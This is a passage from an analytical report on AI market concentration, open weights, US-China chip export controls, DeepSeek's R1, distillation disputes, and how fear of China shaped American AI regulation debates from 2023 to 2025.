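The founders' prediction may have failed partly because they acted on it. Without OpenAI, Google might have had no serious competitor for some years, but it might also have moved more slowly. Several readers of the emails on LessWrong argue that the founders made matters worse by starting a race with DeepMind. Altman's claim that AGI was coming anyway was partly self-fulfilling, because he then helped to build it. In December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI no chance of mattering unless it changed dramatically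 and raised billions of dollars a year. It did go on to raise billions, so his forecast was more accurate than it looks.

The fear was also about the moment when somebody builds AGI. Even in a market with four leading companies, one could pull far ahead and become the single winner. Competition in 2026 is therefore good evidence that DeepMind did not win early, but weaker evidence about whether one company will win later.

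### Concentration from models to chips

The companies that compete to build models buy many of the same inputs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the markets for these inputs, using figures available in July 2026. He used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. Four equal companies, for example, give

25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500

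and a monopoly gives 100², or 10,000. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same result.

| Market | Share of the largest suppliers | Index | Equal to how many equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% for the largest | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the largest three | 1,410 | 7.1 |
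| Chip design software | 74% for the largest three | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for the largest | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Packaging joins a processor and its memory into a working AI chip. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips, but he puts one company's share at about 86 percent, which alone makes the index at least 7,396. A single country dominates the production of some raw materials. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, which gives an index of 9,804.

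The danger with gallium is that the supply might stop, since it is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would hardly matter. Akimitsu also found that much of this concentration comes from where companies built refineries rather than from geology. China has 1.3 percent of the world's cobalt reserves but refines 79 percent of the world's cobalt. American competition authorities can block a merger of cloud companies, but they cannot create a competitor to the Dutch company ASML or open a refinery abroad. Governments use export controls and subsidies instead, as the United States has done with chips in its contest with China.

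The figure for models is the least reliable in the table. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, so it covers customers who can easily switch and leaves out people who go straight to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The whole market is probably more concentrated. The cloud figure is based on revenue and may not match who owns the computers that train AI. Because each line covers a separate market, the table doesn't show that some companies operate in several. Google builds models, rents out computers and designs its own AI chips, while Microsoft rents out computers and owns nearly a quarter of OpenAI.

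These links are one reason to doubt that a low index for models means power is widely spread. Another is that the index measures shares of sales. A company with a small share could still have great influence if governments or hospitals depended on it, and even a large share might give a company little influence if its customers could easily leave.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry's belief in scale entrenches a few firms. Since about 2012, researchers have improved AI largely by using more data and computing power. Google, Microsoft and other large companies already had both, along with the money to hire the best researchers and buy promising rivals. New companies seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023, but two years later the main companies were still Microsoft,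 Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI with Microsoft's backing, and Anthropic with Amazon's and Google's. Cloud companies profit from selling computing power regardless of which model succeeds.

AI Now also claimed that AI had no profitable use, even on the horizon. That claim looks weak now that OpenAI's yearly revenue has reached about $50 billion, although the company was still making large losses in 2025. The argument about entrenchment does not depend on that claim, and losses may even help the largest companies, because they can bear them for longer.

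Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make a related legal case. Narechania had argued earlier that AI has the characteristics of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the idea with a factory that could make all the world's ping-pong balls. A second factory would be wasteful, and if the two competed on price, neither would recover its construction costs. Training a frontier model is similarly expensive, while answering one more question is cheap. A popular model may also collect more user data, which helps improve it and attract more users.

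Goldstein and Salib reject both comparisons. Capability grows more and more slowly as a developer adds compute, so the last improvement costs the most. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and the leader spends $1 billion, a company willing to stay one step behind needs only $100 million, and less once better methods become known. So the second factory is cheap if it opens a little later. As for user data, developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed practice problems than on a large number of users.

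They also argue that some market power may be useful, because the hope of high profits encourages companies to innovate, just as patents do. They recommend that governments leave the market for models alone for now, and warn that price controls could raise prices and make models worse in the long run.

Goldstein and Salib's case is strong for the models people can buy today. It is weaker as a prediction because it depends on followers staying about six months behind. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, six months could become a very large lead. Followers also need chips, and Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave the markets for chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. AI Now's case is strongest in those markets, so the two sides disagree less than their conclusions imply.

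In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra find fierce competition among the leading AI developers, but think that the advantages of size may concentrate the market later. They think that with more powerful AI, this could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power. Lower prices would not rule out such an accumulation. Goldstein and Salib describe one possible future in which AI companies have no monopoly and very thin profit margins, but are still "immensely powerful".

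### What open weights spread

Open weights are the closest remaining option to OpenAI's original remedy for one company controlling AI. Users can run a published model privately and adapt it to their own work. They can also remove its safety training, and Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that users did this to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Sutskever accepted this danger in 2016. It comes with the benefit because the developer gives up control over both good and bad users.

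But the parameters do not give a developer the means to make a better model, which requires training data, practice problems, skilled staff and above all a great deal of compute. OpenAI learned in its open years that published knowledge helps little without compute. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms for its own project. DeepMind was the larger laboratory, and OpenAI had no access to its chips.

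Even running a model takes hardware. A small company may need only a few machines, but a company that wants to replace thousands of workers with AI agents needs far more, and will probably rent them from one of the large cloud providers. Arbel and colleagues think the returns from automating work have a good chance of going to the few companies that develop and own the technology, though they say this is not guaranteed. Open weights make that outcome less likely, because cheap copies limit what a developer can charge. But open weights do less to limit the profits of chip makers and cloud companies, which can earn money from both open and closed models.

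Users of open weights also depend on developers continuing to publish new ones. If Meta, DeepSeek and other developers stopped, users could keep the models they had already downloaded, but within a year or two those models would be far behind the most capable ones, and only organisations with enough compute could train replacements.

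## The United States and China: chips, models and who leads

Sam Altman and Elon Musk feared what DeepMind might do for Google, and Chinese military researchers saw the laboratory as a sign of what the American state could do. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of the game Go, in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. According to Kania's *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017), the Chinese military held high-level seminars after the match against Lee. Some of its strategists concluded that AI could take over part of a commander's work, and that battles might one day move too fast for people to follow. Chinese censors banned websites from showing the match against Ke live.

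In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to estimate how much more the military published about AI than it would have without AlphaGo. The increase was large enough that Xiao called the program's release a "Sputnik moment" for China. It shows that officers were paying attention to AI, but doesn't establish that they were building weapons.

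DeepMind was a London laboratory with a private owner, but the Chinese reading had some basis, because a government can buy what companies make. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that by 2025 the Pentagon had made awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

### China's plan and the American commission

On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan for AI. Under the plan, China would keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. According to Hoover Institution research, Beijing decided to back AI partly because of AlphaGo and partly because of early American steps towards a national AI strategy.

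In the plan (DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017), the State Council also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers. It also wanted to use AI to track changes in "group cognition" and psychology to keep society stable. The plan was therefore about the Chinese state's power over its own citizens as well as China's power abroad.

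Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme of the time, was created almost three months before the Chinese plan, though it looks like an American reply to it. The memo that created it, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team Project Maven* (2017), is dated 26 April and mentions "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors" without naming a country. The project's first task was to pick out objects in drone video for the war against Islamic State.

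Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary who started Maven, later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commission's *Final Report*, published in 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends did not change. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called China "an AI peer in many areas" and wrote that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete.

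The commission wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It also wanted about $35 billion for chip factories, and Schmidt and Work expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in later years. The 15 commissioners included Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, Andrew Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. All four companies sell computing to the government, so they stood to gain if it took the advice. But the commissioners did have evidence for their concern, since a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could have cut off most of the world's supply of advanced chips. In 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in subsidies for chip manufacturing, and chip makers became the first group to clearly benefit from the alarm.

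### How chip controls work and where they leak

The commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The Biden administration went further. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Officials repeated the phrase when they explained the new export controls, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced those controls on 7 October in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Their stated purpose was to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses.

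Developers need chips to train models, run experiments that lead to better methods, and answer users' requests. American companies design most of the best AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with ASML machines that print circuits using extreme ultraviolet light. If China cannot buy these chips, it has to make its own, and without ASML's best machines it can make only slower chips in smaller numbers. Chinese developers then have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or serve fewer customers.

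The 2022 rule restricts this chain at several points. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, lists new licence requirements for particular products and limits on certain customers, certain uses and the work that Americans may do. It also lists foreign direct product rules, which apply to goods that companies in other countries make with American technology and let Washington block a sale between Taiwan and China.

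Companies have found legal ways around the export controls. Nvidia sold China the H800, a version of its best chip with slower connections to other chips, until the United States banned it in October 2023. Others have been accused of breaking the controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. The paper cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia. The controls did not prevent this because they covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them.

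The US government has repeatedly changed its policy on chip exports to China. In Senate testimony on 2 December 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, the Anthropic executive Chhabra (2025) urged the government not to allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. Within a week President Trump said he would allow them in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls then pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

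On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on chip exports again. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes closer scrutiny of chip sales to foreign data centres and licence requirements for five more countries. According to Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026), the countries are Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, and the aim is to stop Chinese customers from using data centres there remotely. The administration was divided over chip sales, and Trump was due to visit China that week.

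American companies are also divided over chip sales to China. Nvidia makes money from the sales, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. Each company would profit from the policy it presents as good for the country.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this kind of model only four months earlier and had kept its methods secret. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published its method, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and charged $2.19 per million tokens (pieces of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60.

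Many people were struck above all by a training cost of less than $6 million. The figure came from a report DeepSeek had published in December 2024 on V3, the model from which it built R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

The $6 million covered one successful training run of V3. DeepSeek stated in the report that it had left out earlier research and experiments, and the sum also leaves out salaries and the price of buying chips. It also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek put at $294,000 in September 2025. A newcomer could not have built R1 for $6 million, and it was misleading to compare that sum with an American company's whole research budget. A fairer comparison is with the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model from 2024, which Anthropic's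 chief executive, Dario Amodei, put at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek still spent less, but the difference was much smaller than the headlines implied.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent, and the company lost about $590 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Many investors apparently reasoned that if good models needed fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer. But cheaper models can also lead people to use AI more, and in July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

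Some people concluded that export controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Michael Kuiken, who served on a congressional commission on China, told The Washington Times (2025) that "engineers are going to engineer", and that they might find solutions American laboratories had no reason to look for. Amodei drew the opposite lesson, arguing in an essay that month that efficient methods make each chip more valuable, so a country with more chips gains more from those methods. He thought that if controls kept China from getting millions of chips, the United States might take a temporary lead and make it last.

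R1 does not settle this dispute. DeepSeek used H800s, which Nvidia had designed to satisfy the first version of the controls, so its success is a poor test of stricter ones. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group that studies China, notes that DeepSeek denied using illegally imported chips. It adds that Chinese companies may have obtained banned chips through Singapore, though Singapore disputes this. It also notes that outsiders had recognised DeepSeek as a sophisticated innovator well before R1, although investors had apparently not noticed. Politicians and companies also soon cited R1 in arguments over American AI law.

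### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two possible worlds in 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped smuggling, closed foreign data centres to Chinese companies and prevented them from copying American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gains influence by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply in poorer countries.

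The paper's main evidence concerns computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis finding that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimated that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

A simple calculation shows what a lead of 12 to 24 months would require. Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and China learns them as soon as the United States does. A Chinese developer with an eleventh of the compute could then match an American model after

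log 11 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.2 years.

If methods improve tenfold a year, the delay is about one year. It would be shorter if the Chinese developer were adding chips, and longer if new methods stayed secret. So Anthropic's range is plausible, but it depends on how quickly methods improve and spread as well as on export controls.

The compute figures are also uncertain. Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that companies probably made a hundred times as many of them. Those estimates put China's output of computing power at about 0.25 percent of the American-designed total, whereas the later paper puts Huawei's alone at 4 percent of Nvidia's. The figures cover different years and companies, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixteenfold gap. Both still indicate a large American advantage.

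Xiao argues that governments tend to impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, and that the United States restricted chips as China was nearing technological independence. Anthropic, however, sees little evidence that China will soon catch up in chips. If Huawei's output does fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's, either China was further from independence than Xiao suggests, or the controls on chip-making machines have kept China from reaching it.

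Anthropic would benefit from its own advice, because in its preferred scenario a few laboratories lead the world and all of them are American. It presents this as a lead for democracies, but leaves out the danger Rendall and colleagues raised, that an American lead could serve a dictator in the United States.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often distill their own large models. DeepSeek, for example, openly used answers from its R1 model to train six smaller models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

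On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Anthropic had already accused Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers, and called this industrial espionage. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November.

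Distillation itself is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify that what it calls "distillation attacks" are illegal, which suggests that existing law does not settle the question. The use of fraudulent accounts is easier to object to than distillation itself.

It is also unclear how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. American companies can count suspicious accounts, but they cannot tell from the count how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Distillation does little to replace compute, because a developer still needs chips to train on the original model's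 answers and to run the finished model. A company that depends on distillation will also find it hard to overtake the developer of the original model.

### Who leads in 2026

The answer depends on what one measures:

| Measure | Who leads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | United States | A lead of at least several months, by Anthropic's estimate in May 2026 |
| Compute | United States | Far more advanced chips, and about 11 times China's compute if controls tighten |
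| Chip production | United States and its partners | Huawei's output is about 4 percent of Nvidia's, though Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan |
| Robots and factories | China | A manufacturing and defence industry more than twice the size of America's, according to Chhabra |
| Electricity | China | More than 400 gigawatts of new capacity in 2024, over ten times the American addition |
| Adoption | Unclear | American models lead among large businesses; Chinese models are cheap and easy to download |

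Estimates of how far the best Chinese models lag behind the best American ones are less precise than they look. A Chinese model may match an American one on programming tests after six months but take much longer to match it on work that lasts for days. Companies also keep some of their strongest models private, so outsiders can compare only what each side has released.

China's advantage in robots is much clearer. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. American factories installed about 34,000. China could therefore use a new model in manufacturing sooner, even if an American company built it first.

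Adoption is the hardest to judge because downloads, sales and useful work are different things. In *Red Lines* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, which they release as open weights and price to undercut American ones. But Anthropic says businesses use these models less than the leading closed ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes the Chinese military and, to a lesser extent, the police adopting DeepSeek's models.

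### Would a lead be decisive?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. In this view, AI takes over AI research, so the leader's AI improves faster than anyone else's. The leader then uses it to design new weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks, until it can disarm its rivals with little loss to itself.

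A lead of a few months could matter much more if progress sped up. If some measure of capability doubles every year, a country six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the country 64 times as capable. The dominance doctrine depends on something like the second case, and on rivals being unable to catch up or strike first.

The military step is the most doubtful. To disarm a nuclear power safely, a country would have to destroy or intercept almost every weapon, including those on submarines, because even a few remaining weapons could kill millions of people. Patell and Guest think this may be technically impossible, since so many demanding conditions would have to hold at once.

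Others think that the gains from AI will spread. American Affairs summarises the investor Kai-Fu Lee's view that AI resembles electricity, so power will go more to those who find good uses for it than to those with the most sophisticated models. A Harvard Kennedy School interview similarly suggests that the decisive contest may be to spread AI through the economy. Methods spread as researchers publish and change jobs, but compute does not, as OpenAI found in its rivalry with DeepMind.

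Researchers at Stanford University describe two possible futures. In one, a few frontier laboratories pull away, and other countries may come to depend on American AI. In the other, open models remain good enough for most purposes, so being first matters less. The second fits better so far because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, but automated AI research could change that.

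Beijing seems to be pursuing both wide use of AI and frontier research. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that the Chinese government sees the two goals as supporting each other and is not indifferent to AGI. Rendall and colleagues noted that China is not openly racing to superintelligence, but Jamestown's argument makes that less reassuring. The state of the race became an urgent issue in American politics later in 2026, when Amodei proposed slowing the development of frontier models.

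### Reassuring a frightened rival

The lead that Anthropic recommends as a protection could look like a threat to Chinese leaders. If they thought the United States would soon be able to destroy their state, they might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war and even if they were wrong about the technology. Patell and Guest use the word "trampling" for using powerful AI to threaten a rival's survival, and they therefore ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not do this.

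A promise would not be enough, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Spending money to show good faith would not help much either, because an aggressive America would spend it too. It would have even more to gain from avoiding an attack while it finished its AI. A government may also change its mind, or lose an election to people with other aims.

Patell and Guest show the last problem with a small model. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the rival, *V* what it would lose if trampled, and *p* the chance that a restrained America later becomes aggressive. The rival holds back only if

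*p* × *V* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c* / *V*.

If China would lose 20 units from war and 100 from being trampled, it would tolerate up to a 20 percent chance of being trampled before choosing war. It would tolerate a smaller chance if being trampled meant a larger loss.

They suggest combining several measures that would be weak on their own:

- regular diplomacy about how the United States intends to use AI;
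- respect for other countries' sovereignty in the written rules that developers train their models to follow;
- closer supervision by Congress of secret weapons programmes, covert action and first strikes;
- officials with a record of restraint in the jobs that matter most.

Developers cannot yet make models follow such rules reliably, and someone could later undo the training. China would also have to verify that the United States had no secret data centre with a different model, which might mean inspecting large stocks of American chips.

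Some of Patell and Guest's other ideas would restrict the United States more. It could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. It could also build weapons that physically cannot fire first, or arrange for some of its own assets to be destroyed automatically if it struck first. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such limits today.

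Reassurance would be easier if China doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, or expected to catch up. Promises to China would then have to last only until the balance of power changed. But even modest measures could alarm Beijing. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons might convince Chinese officers that such weapons were close, much as AlphaGo had convinced them of American power.

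## How fear of foreign AI shaped debates on regulation, 2023 to 2025

American companies and politicians also used fear of Chinese technology when arguing about domestic laws. In 2018 senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he told them that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. Abiri adds that Zuckerberg's notes for the hearing included a similar answer in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook. Between 2023 and 2025 this became a standard argument against AI rules, but it did not always succeed.

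### The Senate hearings

In May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of six hearings on the oversight of AI. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted passages from all six hearings, about 15 hours of testimony, into themes. Three ideas kept coming up: AI would bring enormous benefits, nobody could stop it, and the American companies building it were serving the country's values and interests. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

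Rijul Gupta, who ran Deep Media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven rules, which he contrasted with America's traditional reliance on markets. William Dally of Nvidia wanted the senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese developers were building the Communist Party's values into AI, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy. Leach groups these remarks together, but only Gupta was clearly arguing against a type of regulation, and Coons's worry could equally justify more regulation.

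Leach also sees a contradiction in the testimony, because witnesses described AI as unstoppable yet so fragile that strict rules might stall it. But the two claims are compatible if AI is inevitable somewhere in the world and only the American lead is fragile. This race argument explains why people who say nobody can stop AI so often talk about China too.

The study shows how people talked at the hearings, but it can't show what effect their words had. Leach quotes representative statements but doesn't count how often each theme appeared. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for attendance. It lists ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but elsewhere it puts the number of witnesses at 21, which would make industry slightly less than half.

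In the hearings, fear of China was an argument against stopping AI much more than against regulating it. Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, but several people who feared China also wanted one. At the first hearing, Sam Altman suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models. Dario Amodei testified that a pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values", and in the same testimony asked for a system of testing and auditing. In September 2023 the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, proposed licences for advanced models and export controls to keep such models from China. Blumenthal had earlier dismissed a pause as something that was not going to happen.

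The companies later hardened their position. Abiri notes that when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Ted Cruz, the Republican who chaired the hearing, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, both spoke of beating China.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website against the bill. Transformer reports that the site warned Californians the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

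Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September in a message that did not mention China. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for something risky, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. DeepSeek's V3 model soon strengthened this objection, because its training run was far below both of the bill's thresholds.

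Governor Newsom may have had reasons he didn't state, and the campaign against the bill may have made a veto easier. Opponents, including OpenAI, warned that companies and engineers would leave California, and his veto message stressed that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Fear of losing them to other states could explain his caution even if competition with China played no part. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

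### The ban that failed

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that barred states from enforcing laws on AI for ten years. Federal law often overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption, but Congress usually replaces the state rules with federal ones, and this clause did not. Under the Senate's version, states could regulate AI, but those that did would lose access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

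Supporters of the ban repeatedly invoked China. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote the head of a technology trade group who called the ban "important in the race against China" and a lobbyist who said that differing state laws would slow America down. They also quote advertisements with the line "we can’t let China get the upper hand". OpenAI had written to the White House in March that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. In the same letter, which mentioned China more than 30 times by Transformer's count, OpenAI also asked for looser copyright limits on training data.

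On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz, the ban's main sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. He had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, on a five-year ban with exceptions for laws on child safety and on musicians' voices and likenesses, but she withdrew because she thought the exceptions were too weak. Seventeen Republican governors and forty state attorneys general from both parties had also objected to the ban, mostly because Congress would be taking away the states' power to protect their residents.

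The race argument therefore failed although hardly anyone in the Senate had rejected its premise. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had warned that if America fell behind China in AI it would "fall behind everywhere", and he voted to strike the ban. So did Hawley, who had introduced a bill that January to cut American AI off from China. They could believe that America was in a race and still doubt that a Tennessee law about singers' voices would make it lose. The sponsors had to show that state laws would slow the leading laboratories much, and that this mattered more than the harms those laws addressed, but they did not convince enough Republicans of either point.

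### What voters think

The ban was also unpopular. Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site, reported a poll of 1,022 voters from 20 to 22 May 2025 in which 59 percent opposed the ban and 25 percent supported it. Republicans opposed it by 50 percent to 31. Common Sense Media, which had led a coalition of 77 groups against the ban, seems to have presented the same poll in *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*. The Institute for Family Studies (2025), which also campaigned against the ban, found that voters opposed it by three to one.

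Most Americans care whether their country leads in AI. In a survey of 2,000 people reported in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent rated the importance of U.S. leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and 37 percent chose 10. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults a similar question, and only 22 percent said U.S. leadership was not too important or not at all important.

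In an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, most preferred stricter AI rules even when the question said that America might lose its lead to China as a result (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). The same polling company had found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to slow China's AI development, and that most also wanted stricter rules at home even if American companies became less competitive.

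For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against proposed rules. Experts on each side had reviewed the arguments. On rules for AI that makes important decisions, between 59 and 69 percent found the opposing arguments convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, and between 77 and 84 percent found the supporting arguments convincing. After seeing both, 79 percent wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone used them, compared with 81 percent in March 2024. Support barely changed between the two surveys, a period in which DeepSeek's R1 and the White House's plan for winning the AI race both appeared.

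None of these surveys measured how much mentioning China changes people's answers, which would require asking two random groups about the same rule and mentioning China to only one. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a similar experiment that GovAI, a research centre then at Oxford, ran with 2,000 Americans in 2018. Some read a short article urging investment in AI to stay ahead of China, others read one of two warnings that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war, and the rest read no article. The call to stay ahead changed opinions very little. One of the warnings, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement with more spending on military AI by 27 percent. The experiment covered weapons and cooperation with China rather than domestic rules, and it predated most people's first use of a chatbot, so it is only weak evidence that the race argument does little to persuade the public.

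The wording of a message also matters. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed almost 6,200 voters quotations without saying who had written them. Thirty-five percent agreed with David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, that America must help its companies win and clear away red tape, while 21 percent disagreed. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment. The Pope's statement was likely to do better than a policy with trade-offs because it requires nobody to give anything up.

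Strong support for regulating AI extends beyond America, and beyond democracies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States.

### The Action Plan and the executive order

The race argument was more successful where no vote in Congress was needed. On 23 July 2025, three weeks after the ban failed, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In the opening line, the White House said the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for less regulation, faster permits for data centres and more government purchases of AI, and told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money.

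The administration justified the plan mainly by pointing to China, but its hostility to AI rules predated the events it cited. Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and Sacks later said that R1 proved Trump right. R1 gave the decision a better defence but cannot have caused it, because the Republican Party had already promised the cancellation in its July 2024 platform, saying that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

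In late 2025, Republican leaders tried again to add preemption of state AI laws to a must-pass bill, this time the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order against those laws on 11 December. The order described a race with "adversaries" for supremacy and argued that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. In it, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money. He also directed Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a "minimally burdensome" federal framework (quoted in Toscano and Stone).

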